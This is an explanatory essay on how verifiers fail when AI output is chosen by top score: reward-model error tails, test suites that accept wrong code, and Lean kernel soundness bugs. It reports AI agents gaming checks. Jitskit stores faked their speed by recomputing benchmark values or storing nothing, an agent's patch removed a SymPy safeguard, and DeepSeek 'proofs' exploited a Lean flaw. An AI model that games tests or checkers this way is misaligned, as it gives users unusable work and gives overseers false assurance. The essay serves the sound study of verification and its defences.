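Gui and colleagues obtain similar results for top-score selection when quality has an upper limit. With normal error, the winner's quality approaches the maximum as the pool grows. With Laplace error it levels off somewhere between the average and the maximum, and with power-law error it returns to the average, though this may take a very large pool. In simulations with up to 512 candidates, they drew the error from Student's t-distribution, which has heavy tails that get thinner as its degrees of freedom increase. With 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom, quality rose and then fell in every setting. With 30 it was still rising at 512 candidates, although the theory implies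 it must eventually fall.

### When errors depend on quality

Under all these theorems, extreme selection can at worst erase its own benefit. The polished-failure example ends up much lower, at almost zero, because its errors depend on quality, and only wrong candidates have large positive errors.

Kwa and colleagues think that errors are not independent of quality in practice, and they show that even light-tailed errors can then easily defeat selection. Suppose quality is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The checker adds normal error with mean 0 and standard deviation 2 to the scores of candidates with quality between −1 and 1, and scores all others perfectly. The scores are unbiased at every level of quality, and no error is heavy-tailed. Yet the highest scores go almost entirely to middling candidates with lucky errors, and the expected quality of the winner tends to 0, the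 average.

Gui and colleagues consider a checker whose scoring errors are normally distributed, with a spread that depends on the candidate's quality. They show that as the pool grows, the quality of the highest-scoring candidate approaches the level where the errors spread most widely. If that is the lowest level, choosing the top scorer from a large enough pool gives worse results than choosing at random. In one simulated case where quality declined, the checker's ranking accuracy was still 83%.

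Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, work out the case of correct and wrong answers. They treat top-score selection as a contest between the best-scoring correct answer and the best-scoring wrong one. Let the scores of correct answers be normal with mean m and standard deviation v, and those of wrong answers normal with mean m′ and standard deviation v′. What happens from one candidate to two depends on which mean is higher. With very many candidates, the wider distribution wins, whatever the means are. This gives four patterns:

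| | Correct scores more spread out | Wrong scores more spread out |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct answers have the higher mean** | Success rises towards 100% | Success rises, then falls towards zero |
| **Wrong answers have the higher mean** | Success falls, then rises towards 100% | Success falls towards zero |

The highest of N normal scores is roughly the mean plus the standard deviation times √(2 log N), where log is the natural logarithm. Setting the two maxima equal gives the pool size at which wrong answers catch up:

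N* = exp((m − m′)² / (2(v′ − v)²)).

N* is very sensitive to the spread of the scores. Suppose correct answers score 2 on average with a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers score 0 on average. If the wrong answers' standard deviation is 1.5, N* is about 3,000. If it is 2, N* is about 7. Yano and colleagues offer N* as a rough scale, not as the best pool size. At N* the two maxima are level, so a correct answer wins only about half the time. In an example like the first one, the success rate has already been falling for a while by then.

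### Measuring selection pressure

Choosing from 1,000 candidates is a more extreme selection than choosing from ten, and researchers usually express the difference as

log N − (N − 1)/N.

The formula comes from the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, here the distribution of submitted candidates from the generator's own. The divergence is the average, over submitted candidates, of the logarithm of how many times likelier selection made each one. When the best of N is submitted, a candidate at rank u becomes Nu^(N − 1) times as likely. The average of log(Nu^(N − 1)) is log N plus N − 1 times the average of log u. The average of log u is −1/N, so the divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N.

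The formula gives 0 for one candidate, 1.4 for ten, 3.6 for a hundred and 5.9 for a thousand. Beyond the first few candidates, each tenfold increase adds about 2.3. The formula does not depend on the checker, so it measures how strongly the system selects but not whether the selection helps. Researchers can use the value to compare different pool sizes, or selection with training, on one scale, and plots of measured over-optimisation in reward models often use it as the horizontal axis.

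*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula is only an upper bound, though many papers state it as an exact value. The derivation above assumes a continuous ranking without ties. The formula is nearly exact if every possible output is so improbable that the pool is unlikely to contain the same one twice. That assumption is often reasonable for long texts, but not for short answers. The paper gives the example of a generator with two equally likely outputs, one of which scores higher. Drawing more candidates can at most double the probability of the better output, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, while the value given by the formula keeps growing.

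Tied scores have the same effect. In the polished-failure example with random tie-breaking, the true divergence at ten candidates is 1.1 rather than 1.4. The divergence can never exceed 4.6, the natural logarithm of 100, because selection can make a polished failure at most 100 times as likely.

The slow growth of the divergence also distinguishes selection from training. Kwa and colleagues prove that if a reward model's scores are heavy-tailed, a model can reach an arbitrarily high average score while staying arbitrarily close to its starting distribution and gaining nothing in quality. It can do this by occasionally producing outputs with extremely high scores. Choosing the best of N can't raise the average score as much with so little divergence. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) derives a bound under which the average score grows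 no faster than a power of log N, for a broad class of scores that includes some heavy-tailed ones. The bound limits only the score, and the winner's true quality can still fall back to the average.

### Does the decline happen with real checkers?

A larger pool does not always make the highest-scoring candidate worse. If, in the example, the 1% of candidates scoring 9 were correct and half of the 30% scoring 8 were wrong, top-score success would approach 100% as the pool grew, while a random pick from everything scoring at least 8 would approach only 52%. Which rule is better depends on how often the top-scoring candidates are correct, and one has to measure that.

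Gui and colleagues used public data in which four generators had each written 32 answers per prompt. They tested 13 reward models on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science, general knowledge, instruction-following and code, which makes 65 combinations. In 59 of them, the top eighth of the ranking was correct at least as often as the average answer. All six exceptions were on MBPP+, a set of Python exercises with extended tests. In one of the six, with the reward model Eurus-RM-7B, the success rate peaked at two candidates and then fell 5.9 percentage points by 32. In three others, it fell from the second candidate onwards, with the largest drop, 17 points, for InternLM2-7B.

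They also had four reward models score 256 answers per problem on MATH-500 and GSM8K. None showed a statistically clear decline when given both the question and the answer. The only clear decline occurred when a Tulu reward model was given the MATH-500 answers without the questions. Success peaked at four candidates and was 6 points lower at 256. The missing question may not fully explain the decline, because it disappeared when the researchers masked the question but kept the conversation format.

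Yano and colleagues scored 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a generator, using six reward models that rank high on a standard benchmark. Correct answers had the higher average score in 89% of cases, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. According to their theory, this combination makes the success rate rise and then fall as the pool grows, and some of the measured success curves did decline.

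The wider spread in wrong answers' scores is weaker evidence than it looks, because some wrong answers are garbled or unfinished. These can score extremely low, which increases the spread without putting any wrong answer at the top. In a normal distribution, a wide lower half implies a wide upper half, but real scores need not be symmetric.

Differences in method also explain some of the apparent conflict between the two sets of results. Yano and colleagues looked at individual problems and pools of up to 10,000 candidates, while Gui and colleagues averaged over each benchmark and stopped at 32 or 256. An average can keep rising while success on some problems falls sharply, and a flaw in the top thousandth of the ranking has little effect in a pool of 32.

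There is little direct evidence about the tails of reward-model errors. Kwa and colleagues found that scores from two small reward models were roughly normally distributed, though the result on random text was ambiguous. They tested one of the models on 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model. Light-tailed scores are evidence of light-tailed errors, but not proof, and 16,000 samples are too few to learn much about one-in-a-million outputs. Even if the errors are light-tailed, the highest-scoring candidate could still get worse as the pool grows if errors depend on quality.

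Even a single scoring method can beat language-model judges on one benchmark and lose to them on another. Iyengar tested the score from Weaver, a system that combines many imperfect checkers, on answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. On MATH-500, the highest-scoring answer was right 86% to 93% of the time for pools of 4 to 64, compared with about 81% when language-model judges accepted or rejected answers. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the highest-scoring answer was right about 43% of the time, compared with 46% to 49% for a single judge call per answer.

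## What do tests miss?

Suppose a prompt asks for a Python function that takes a list and returns its items without repeats, in the order in which they first appear. The tests check that the list 3, 3, 5 gives 3, 5 and that an empty list gives an empty list. The generator writes four candidates:

```python
def unique_a(items):
    return sorted(set(items))

def unique_b(items):
    result = []
    for item in items:
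        if item not in result:
            result.append(item)
    return result

def unique_c(items):
    return [3, 5] if items else []

def unique_d(items):
    return tuple(dict.fromkeys(items))
```

The first three pass both tests. `unique_a` sorts the items, so it would turn 5, 3 into 3, 5, but both test lists are already in order. `unique_b` always returns the right items, but it compares each item with all the different items found so far. A list of a million different items needs about 500 billion comparisons, which takes hours. `unique_c` contains the answers to the two tests and is useless for anything else. `unique_d` is correct and fast but fails both tests because it returns a tuple, a list-like type that Python never treats as equal to a list. The prompt didn't specify which type to return.

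Passing the tests shows only that a program worked on the tested inputs, on the test machine, during that run. Any broader claim about the program is an inference. That inference is fairly safe if the program's author never saw the tests, because few people would write `unique_c` by accident. It is much weaker if the program was found through a long search for one that passes.

*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) sorts these failures into three kinds. In an evaluation gap, the program breaks a written requirement on an input that the tests didn't try, as `unique_a` and `unique_c` do. A requirement gap is a difference between what people wrote down and what they wanted, such as an unstated need for speed. A model gap is a difference between the conditions that the tests assume and the real ones, as when the tests use lists of three items and the users have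 lists of a million. ("Model" here means a set of assumptions about the world, not an AI model.) Better testing can narrow the evaluation gap and a formal proof can close it, but neither helps with a missing requirement or a false assumption.

### Inputs that nobody tried

Early code benchmarks had few tests, and many wrong programs passed them. In 2022 the DeepMind team behind AlphaCode, a system for programming contests, took 50 problems from each of several datasets and read one passing program per problem. The program was wrong for 60% of the problems from APPS, a large collection of programming problems, and 30% of those from HumanEval, which has about eight tests per exercise. For its own dataset, CodeContests, the team made extra tests by altering existing inputs and keeping those on which known correct programs agreed. Increasing the number of tests per problem from about 12 to about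 200 reduced the share of passing programs that were wrong from 62% to 4%. However, 46% of passing programs were still either wrong or too slow.

A year later the EvalPlus project gave HumanEval about 80 times as many tests, and measured pass rates fell by up to 29%. Stroebl and colleagues used EvalPlus's extended sets, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, as ground truth.

Changes to a large software project are harder to test than short functions, because a change in one place can break code elsewhere. SWE-bench takes real issues from 12 Python projects and grades a candidate patch with the tests that accompanied the developers' own fix. At least one of these tests must go from failing to passing, and tests that passed before must still pass. The benchmark runs only the test files the developers edited for that fix.

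Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, checked the passing patches of three tools on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that people had screened for quality. They first ran all of the developers' test files in each project, including those the benchmark doesn't run. On average, 7.8% of the patches that had passed the benchmark failed these tests, which lowered the tools' success rates by 4.5 percentage points.

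Wang and colleagues then looked for errors that even the full suites missed. Their program, PatchDiff, gives a language model the candidate patch and the developers' patch and asks it for a test that one passes and the other fails. It found such a test for 29.6% of the passing patches. A difference in behaviour isn't necessarily an error, because developers can often fix an issue in several acceptable ways. The researchers therefore examined 77 of these patches by hand and judged 28.6% certainly wrong. From this they estimate that about 11% of all passing patches were incorrect, which inflated the tools' reported success rates by about 6 percentage points.

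One of the wrong patches concerned SymPy, a library for algebra. With a certain option switched off, creating a point in the plane failed with an error about imaginary coordinates, even if the coordinates were ordinary numbers. The developers repaired the faulty check, whereas the tool's patch skipped it whenever the option was off. This removed the error and passed the tests, but SymPy would then accept points with imaginary coordinates. No test covered that case, presumably because nobody expected a fix to remove the safeguard.

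The study covers one patch from each tool for each issue. A system that kept generating patches until one passed would probably submit a larger share of wrong ones, because on issues it rarely solves it would have more chances to produce a wrong patch that passes. The estimate also can't be applied to current models, whose mistakes may be quite different. By September 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified had reached 97%, but the tests are known to accept wrong patches, so that score doesn't mean 97% of the issues were fixed.

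### Requirements that nobody wrote down

A login page that stores everyone's passwords in plain text will pass if the tests try only one right password and one wrong one. Test writers can easily leave out security, speed under load and readable code because a competent programmer would provide them without being told. A search that selects candidates only for passing the tests may return code that lacks these qualities.

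*The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems* (Liu, Krentsel and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest recent case. It introduces Jitskit, a system in which AI agents design, write and test a key-value store, a simple database that stores values and looks them up by key. Over repeated rounds, the agents tried to make the store as fast as possible for one workload. After about 12 rounds without progress, its speed suddenly rose about sixfold, and it still passed its correctness checks.

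A surprised reviewer read the code and found a pseudo-random number generator in the part that returns values. The benchmark computes each test value from its key and a small seed by a fixed rule. The agent's store kept only a 16-byte seed for each key and recomputed the value on every request. The returned bytes matched what the benchmark had written, so the checks passed, although the store had never saved the values. The seeds were small enough for the whole workload to fit in memory, which explains the speed. A customer's real data follows no such rule, so this store could not have returned it.

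Krentsel and colleagues, an overlapping team, find two of their gaps in this case, and fixing one would not have fixed the other. The requirements omitted the rule that a store must keep whatever values users supply, and the benchmark assumed predictable values.

The case also shows how picking the top-scoring candidate can go wrong even when candidates must pass tests. Jitskit looked for the fastest store among those that passed. There is no particular reason for an ordinary bug to make a program faster, but a store that saves nothing tends to be faster because it has less work to do. Such a candidate can therefore win even if it is very rare, as polished failures can in a large enough pool.

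Liu and colleagues list nine shortcuts of this kind from four runs. One store kept a single bit per key, returned made-up values and ran 37 times as fast. Another used each key directly as a position in an array, which worked only because the test keys were consecutive whole numbers. When the team shuffled the keys, the agent had to write a proper lookup method, and the store lost 17% of its speed. They point out that the array would have been a good optimisation if the real keys had been consecutive too. Whether such a program is a cheat therefore depends on what the user needs, which can't be determined from the code alone.

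Even the finished stores, which had passed every test and beat established databases on speed, weren't ready for real use. The benchmark ran for 30 seconds, so none of the agents' designs reclaimed disk space. Several would have shut down on reaching a fixed size limit, and one would have silently overwritten old keys. Another dropped writes in a situation that, according to a comment in its code, "should be extremely rare." Some designs could handle only one size of value, because the specification had mentioned only one.

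Writing the requirement down often helps. In an early run the specification set a memory budget of 8 GB, and the agent built a store that used all 8 GB while idle and crashed within 30 seconds of starting work. After the team added a request for spare memory, the same agent left about 15% free. But they noticed this omission only because the store crashed during the test, which wouldn't happen with an omission that makes a candidate look better.

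It is even harder to test whether other programmers can work with the code. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed 15 pull requests (proposed changes to a shared code base) written by AI agents. It estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to make one fit to merge. Those that passed all the human-written tests still needed 26 minutes on average, and none needed less than 15 minutes. The projects' own maintainers had taken 1.3 hours on average to make such changes from scratch, so a passing candidate could save a lot of work even if it wasn't finished. The sample is small and these agents are now well over a year old, but the comparison is useful because it measures how much work remains after a program passes its tests.

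### Correct programs that fail

Tests can also be too strict, as `unique_d` showed. In real projects this often happens because the developers wrote the tests for their own fix. A test may call a helper function by the name they chose, or require the exact wording of an error message, when the issue mentions neither. A candidate that fixes the problem in another way then fails. Wang and colleagues recount that OpenAI hired 93 developers to find SWE-bench tasks whose tests were too specific or unrelated to the issue. This screening produced SWE-bench Verified.

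Such false rejects lower the precision ceiling when the suite also accepts some wrong programs, as most do. In the earlier example, the generator solved the task on 20% of tries and the ceiling was 83%. If the checker also requires a particular implementation that only one in ten correct candidates uses, the ceiling falls to 33%, because the tests accept as many wrong programs as before but only a tenth as many correct ones.

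An overly specific test also favours a generator that was trained on the developers' fix, because it can reproduce the expected name or wording from memory.

Loosening a test can make it accept faulty functions. Comparing the outputs as sets, which ignore order and repeats, would let `unique_d` pass, but `unique_a` would then pass on every input, and so would a function that returned its input unchanged. Converting the result to a list before comparing it would accept `unique_d` and still catch the other two. To choose the right repair, the test writer has to decide which features of the output matter, which the prompt left open.

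### When the model writes the tests

Most new programming tasks come without tests, so many systems prompt a language model to write them. Some of these tests are wrong. If a test gives the wrong expected output for `unique`, it rejects every correct program and may accept a wrong one. A system therefore can't discard every candidate that fails a test, and it needs a rule for weighing tests that may be wrong. One such rule, CodeT, groups programs that pass the same tests instead of counting how many tests each program passes.

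*Fewer Bits, More Tries* (Galanti, Susskind and Malach, 2026) measures how much accuracy is lost at each step. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small model from 2024, wrote up to 500 programs for each task in four benchmarks and also wrote the tests. The researchers recorded which tests each program passed and failed. A rule that uses only these results cannot distinguish between two programs that pass and fail the same tests. For example, `unique_a` and `unique_b` have identical results if every test list is already in order.

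No rule that relies only on these test results can do better than someone who knows the right answers, chooses the best pattern of results for each task, and then picks at random among the programs that share it. The gap between CodeT's accuracy and this upper limit is the loss due to the selection rule. The gap between the limit and coverage is the loss due to the tests, which failed to separate correct programs from wrong ones. The remaining tasks had no correct program among the candidates.

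| Benchmark | Solved using CodeT | Lost by the selection rule | Lost by the tests | No correct program among 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ | 77.5% | 6.7% | 6.5% | 9.3% |
| HumanEval+ | 84.1% | 4.3% | 5.4% | 6.1% |
| LiveCodeBench | 26.3% | 7.7% | 8.9% | 57.1% |
| BigCodeBench | 54.7% | 7.0% | 18.6% | 19.7% |

On BigCodeBench, a set of practical tasks that use many software libraries, the best possible selection rule would have raised accuracy from 54.7% to 61.7%. For another 18.6% of tasks, the pool held a correct program that the tests couldn't distinguish from wrong ones, so a better selection rule can't recover those tasks. The tests matter much less on LiveCodeBench, because the model failed all 500 tries on most of the problems.

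The limit assumes that the best pattern is known in advance, but a real selection rule has to estimate it. A better rule would therefore probably help less than the table suggests, and more of the shortfall comes from the tests.

Using a larger model to write the tests hardly helped. With the programs held fixed, replacing the 7-billion-parameter model with a 32-billion-parameter one changed CodeT's accuracy by 0.5 percentage points on MBPP+ and 1.2 on HumanEval+, and barely changed the upper limit. This comparison didn't cover BigCodeBench, where the tests were the biggest problem.

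Some evidence from BigCodeBench points the other way. When each model wrote both the programs and the tests, with 50 programs per task, CodeT's accuracy rose from 49.7% for a model with 3 billion parameters to 62.7% for one with 32 billion. Coverage was about 76% for both. Better tests may not be the reason, because a stronger model also gets a larger share of its programs right, which makes selection easier even with poor tests.

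Human-written tests did much better on the same benchmark. Choosing among fifty programs from a compressed version of the 7-billion-parameter model, the system reached 67.9% with visible human-written tests and 53.5% with tests the model wrote. A single try reached 46.3%. But the visible tests had an unfair advantage. BigCodeBench has no separate public tests, so Galanti and colleagues split each task's suite in two and used one part for selection and the other for grading. Tests by the same author for the same task are likely to check similar things, and a user's own few tests might match the final requirements much less closely.

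### A false premise in the prompt

A model that misreads a task can make the same mistake in the program and in the tests. Suppose the prompt for `unique` also included the false claim that equal items are always adjacent. The generator might write a function that compares each item only with the one before it. The test writer, given the same prompt, would be unlikely to try the list 3, 5, 3. The program would pass all its tests but fail on real data in which equal items are separated.

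In *Verification Trap*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this on HumanEval+, MBPP and LiveCodeBench with five code models, most of them small and none recent. They inserted one misleading sentence into each prompt and left the function's name, its inputs and the hidden grading tests unchanged. As a control, they inserted a true but irrelevant sentence instead. For each prompt, they generated 64 programs and selected one, mainly using tests that a model wrote from the same prompt.

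Accuracy after selection fell by 4 to 14 percentage points in all 11 reported combinations of model and benchmark. In some cases the generator still produced a correct program as often as before. With a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on MBPP, the pool contained a correct program for 78.7% of tasks both with and without the false premise, but the accuracy of the selected program fell from 74.7% to 68.7%. The share of tasks where the system chose a wrong program despite having a correct one in the pool rose from 4% to 10%.

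This doesn't yet prove that the tests were at fault, because a selector as good as before would also do worse with fewer correct programs to choose from. Coverage hadn't changed, but the false premise had made correct programs rarer, and the accuracy of a single try fell from 70.6% to 58.5%.

He and colleagues also found that the false premise made the models write fewer tests whose inputs contradicted it. The share of such tests fell by 9.6 percentage points for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and by 18.9 for the 32-billion-parameter one. The irrelevant sentence had little effect. When they kept the programs from the misleading prompt but removed the false premise from the test writer's prompt, the system overlooked correct programs less often with all three models they tried. So the tests caused part of the loss, though the paper's headline figures combine that part with the damage to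 the programs.

When a prompt describes the data wrongly, the user receives a program that relies on the mistake, together with a set of passing tests that appear to confirm it. The generator has arguably done what the user asked, since it never saw the original task that the hidden tests grade against. Drawing more programs or more tests from the same prompt recovered little of the lost accuracy, while a separate check that didn't depend on the mistaken premise recovered more.

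### How far do more tests help?

A wrong program that fails on a share q of all inputs passes k randomly chosen tests with probability (1 − q)^k. A few random tests will therefore usually catch a program that fails on a large share of inputs, but one that fails on a tiny share can pass many tests.

Suppose a generator solves a task on 1% of tries, and the tests never reject a correct program. Half of the wrong programs fail on one input in two, and the other half fail on one in a thousand.

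| Random tests | Wrong programs that pass | Precision ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 18% | 5% |
| 5,000 | 0.3% | 75% |

The first ten tests remove nearly all the crude failures, and after that the ceiling hardly rises until the suite is large enough to catch the subtle ones. Someone who tried 10 tests and then 1,000 might reasonably conclude that adding tests had stopped helping. Running 5,000 tests is practical for a short function if a trusted slow program can supply the expected outputs, but much less so for a large project in which each test takes a minute.

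Some errors are far rarer than one in a thousand. In 3 of 675 million reads, one of the Jitskit stores returned a value that was half old and half new, because one process was overwriting it while another was reading it. If each read carried the same independent risk, a test with a million reads would miss the error 99.6% of the time. Ten rounds of code review by a language model missed it, but a correctness check that ran on hundreds of millions of reads found it.

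But no number of reads would have exposed the store that recomputed its values, as long as the values came from the benchmark's fixed rule, because its q was zero on those inputs. Liu and colleagues solved the problem with a new kind of test that added a random tag, which the agent couldn't predict, to the values on each run. Similarly, `unique_a` passes any number of tests whose lists are already sorted.

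The useful tests for selection are those on which the remaining candidates produce different outputs. PatchDiff searches for such tests, but it compares each patch with the developers' fix, which a system choosing among candidates for a new task doesn't have. The system can instead compare the candidates with one another to find an input that separates them. It then needs a way to decide which output is right, and agreement among the candidates isn't enough to establish that.

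In Jitskit, a separate agent called the auditor periodically reads the current program, looks for behaviour that passes the tests but defeats their purpose, and writes new tests against it. In one 50-round run that cost $79, the auditor accounted for about 1% of the cost and identified three shortcuts that could have corrupted data. This is a more favourable use of model-written tests than the one Galanti and colleagues studied, where the model wrote its tests from the task description, because the auditor can read the program and target its weaknesses. The auditor still couldn't detect two of the nine shortcuts on the team's list from the code, and only the large correctness check or a human reader found them.

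New tests also become less useful once the generator receives the results. Each failure message reveals a little more about the suite, so later candidates can fit the tests without being correct in general. Krentsel and colleagues recommend keeping some inputs out of the development loop and using them only for the final decision.

Occasionally a test suite can cover every possible input. Krentsel and colleagues give the example of a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers. There are only 65,536 possible pairs of inputs, so a computer can try them all. Passing every test shows that the circuit adds correctly, but not that it is fast enough or stays within its power limit. For two 64-bit numbers there are about 3 × 10^38 pairs, which is more than any computer can test, so a claim about all of them needs a proof.

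## Can a proof checker accept a false proof?

Lean, the proof assistant most popular among mathematicians, checks proofs by computer. In each of the three small theorems below, the formal statement comes before `:=` and the proof after it.

```lean
theorem good (n : Nat) : 0 + n = n := by
  induction n with
  | zero => rfl
  | succ k ih => exact congrArg Nat.succ ih

theorem gap (n : Nat) : 0 + n = n + 1 := by
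  sorry

theorem bad : 0 = 1 := gap 0
```

The first theorem is that 0 + n = n for every natural number n. It needs a proof because Lean defines addition by two rules, n + 0 = n and n + (k + 1) = (n + k) + 1, and neither covers 0 + n directly. The proof is by induction. For n = 0, the first rule gives the result. For the next step, the proof assumes that 0 + k = k, which is `ih` in the code. The second rule turns 0 + (k + 1) into (0 + k) + 1, which equals k + 1 by `ih`.

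The lines after `by` are instructions. Lean runs them to build a proof object, a longer expression that records each rule and what it applies to. The kernel then checks this object. In Lean's logic, a statement is a type and a proof is an expression of that type, so the kernel checks a proof much as a compiler checks that a program never adds a number to a word. Even if the software that builds the object has bugs, the kernel should reject a bad object.

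The second theorem is false, because it gives 0 = 1 when n = 0. `sorry` is Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. Lean compiles the theorem with a warning and treats the placeholder as an axiom, a statement it accepts without proof. The third theorem derives 0 = 1 from the second. It contains no placeholder of its own, so the editor shows the same blue check marks as for the first. The kernel hasn't made a mistake, because 0 = 1 does follow from that axiom.

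The command `#print axioms bad` exposes the problem by listing every axiom the theorem depends on, including the placeholder. According to *Validating a Lean Proof* in the Lean Language Reference, a sound proof should depend on at most three standard axioms. The first makes two statements equal if each implies the other, the second picks an element from any collection that has one, and the third lets mathematicians treat equivalent objects as equal.

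### Why a huge pool is normally harmless

If a proof uses only the standard axioms and the kernel works correctly, acceptance means that every step is valid. Tests, reward models and language-model judges give no guarantee this strong. The kernel rejects any proof with an invalid step, even if the proof is nearly right or reads well, so its false accept rate should be zero and its precision ceiling 100%. If the formal statement is false, the system will submit nothing, however many candidates it samples.

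Mathematicians increasingly depend on proof checkers. Hales (2026) recalls in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took people some 20 work-years and runs to about 500,000 lines. In September 2026, Anthropic's system took 11 days to write a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that, at 13 million lines, nobody is going to read in full.

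Kernels had a good record while people wrote the proofs. *Talk on Formal Verification* (Carneiro, 2016) quotes Lawrence Paulson, who developed the proof assistant Isabelle, as knowing of no published machine proof of a theorem that turned out to be false. Some kernels did have soundness bugs, which let a checker accept a proof of something false. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) reports that nobody found one in the Lean 3 kernel in its entire history, but that Lean 4's developers introduced some when they added features to the kernel for speed. Rocq, an older proof assistant formerly named Coq, had them periodically, which Carneiro attributes to the many interacting features in its kernel.

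### The Collatz "disproof"

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, written with AI assistance and free of placeholders. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd. Lean's official kernel accepted the "disproof", and so did a week-old version of nanoda, a separate kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in another programming language, Rust.

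The disproof was invalid. According to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, by Lean's chief architect (de Moura, 2026), Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of `False`, a statement that can never be true, and reported the bug on 28 July. The developers pushed a fix one hour later and released a corrected version of Lean the same day.

Two unrelated bugs let the disproof through. The official kernel lacked a check on one part of certain complicated definitions. Nanoda had that check but lacked a different one. Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, and it was fixed about a week before the Lean bug was reported, so an up-to-date copy of nanoda should have rejected the disproof. A third checker, lean4lean, shared the official kernel's bug because its code for that part was ported from the official code. De Moura describes the Lean bug as a programming mistake, not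 a flaw in the underlying logic.

It is unclear how one proof came to exploit both bugs. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda report. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, suggested that both bugs surfaced then because models had become good enough to find them.

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI searched the kernel with an AI system specialised in security and found further programming mistakes, which the developers fixed. The Lean Language Reference's release notes for *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), dated 10 August, describe five fixes as soundness fixes without qualification, including the one for the Collatz bug. Two of the five bugs could still affect the result when a user exported the proof and rechecked it separately with the official kernel. De Moura published a second postmortem on 24 August.

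### When the generator can search for a flaw

Suppose a generator finds a valid proof of a hard theorem once in 100,000 tries, and a kernel bug lets through one wrong candidate in ten billion. By the odds formula for accept/reject selection, the odds that an accepted proof is valid are 100,000 to 1. If the generator starts exploiting the bug once in 1,000 tries, the odds fall to 1 to 100, even though the kernel hasn't changed. If the theorem is false, every accepted proof is invalid, and a pool of 10,000 candidates would almost certainly contain one. Without the exploit, the chance would be one in a million.

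A kernel bug also does more damage than a gap in a test suite. A program that memorises the expected outputs for one task is useless on the next, but an exploit that proves a contradiction can be reused to "prove" every theorem, because anything follows from a contradiction. The false accept rate could rise sharply on all tasks at once, and a trial run from before the generator found the bug would not predict the increase.

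A model can exploit a flaw in a proof checker without being asked to. In spring 2025 a theorem-proving model from the Chinese company DeepSeek produced several "proofs" that relied on a flaw in Lean outside the kernel. In *What are all the checks in Mathlib*, Rute, Wieser and Kudryashov (2025) discuss why the usual checks missed it. Lean never registered the theorem, so rechecking the stored proofs found no error, and the normal warning about placeholders didn't appear. Printing the axioms would have exposed the problem, and Rute, Baksys and Dos Santos (2025) report that a different checking server did flag such proofs as incomplete. The effect on DeepSeek's results was probably small. Rute (2025) expected the score on miniF2F, a benchmark of competition problems, to change by one solution, but noted that a trick for triggering the flaw was common in the 7-billion-parameter version.

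As of December 2026, Breitner had seen no AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to, only publicity stunts that made it look that way (*Riemann con leche*, 2026). The DeepSeek case doesn't really contradict this, since a model can arrive at a trick that passes the checker without planning to. Whether the model planned it makes little difference for selection, because the false proof is accepted either way.

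### What each further check still trusts

Lean's guidance separates honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are meant to fool the system. It puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious group. Several extra checks are available for such proofs.

| Check | What it catches | What it still trusts |
|---|---|---|
| Axiom report | Placeholders, extra axioms, reliance on the compiler | The kernel, and that the candidate's code hasn't tampered with Lean |
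| Comparison with a separately written statement | A theorem that differs from the one requested, and most tampering | The sandbox, the comparison tool, the kernel, and whoever wrote the statement |
| Several independent kernels | A bug that only one of them has | Lean's logic, and that no proof fits a bug in every kernel |
| Kernels with consistency proofs | Programming mistakes that would let the kernel accept a contradiction | Set theory, the checker of the consistency proof, and the compiler and runtime |

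Lean's axiom report takes almost no effort to run and can expose a false proof that Lean has accepted. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (September 2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits, presented a few lines of nonsense that earned Lean's blue check marks. Lean can speed up a calculation by running compiled code and accepting the result as an axiom, so a mistake in that code can let Lean accept a false theorem. The flaw in this case was in the compiled code, not the kernel, and the axiom report listed the extra axiom. External checkers have no access to the compiler and can't check proofs of this type, so a selection system that needs independent checking has to refuse them.

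Comparator, a tool from Lean's developers, does the second check. Someone first writes the theorem statement in a trusted file. Comparator then builds the candidate in a sandbox, a closed-off environment, because Lean files can contain programs that run during the build and could delete files or change how Lean reads the theorem. It exports the proof as plain data, replays it through the kernel outside the sandbox, and compares the proved theorem with the trusted one. It doesn't check whether the trusted statement means what the user intended. The Collatz bug could get past comparator (Lean Language Reference, *Lean 4.32.2*, 2026), so the online version now also runs nanoda by default.

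In October 2026 Lean began to ship with four additional kernels, nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron, which a single command can run one after another. The last two come with proofs about themselves (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). Claude wrote con-leche and its consistency proof under Breitner's close supervision. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, meaning that Lean's types and expressions can be interpreted as sets that satisfy the accepted theorems. A contradiction has no such model, so con-leche can't accept one unless set theory is inconsistent or something goes wrong in running the program. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, in about 100 seconds on eight threads.

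The official kernel checked the consistency proof, so the argument is somewhat circular. But a bug in that kernel would matter only if con-leche's proof triggered it, which is a much narrower risk than trusting the kernel with every proof a generator might write. The compiler and runtime are also a risk. Con-ron addresses this with a Rust translation of con-leche and a proof that the translation follows the same checking algorithm, since the same bug is unlikely to exist in both Lean's compiler and Rust's.

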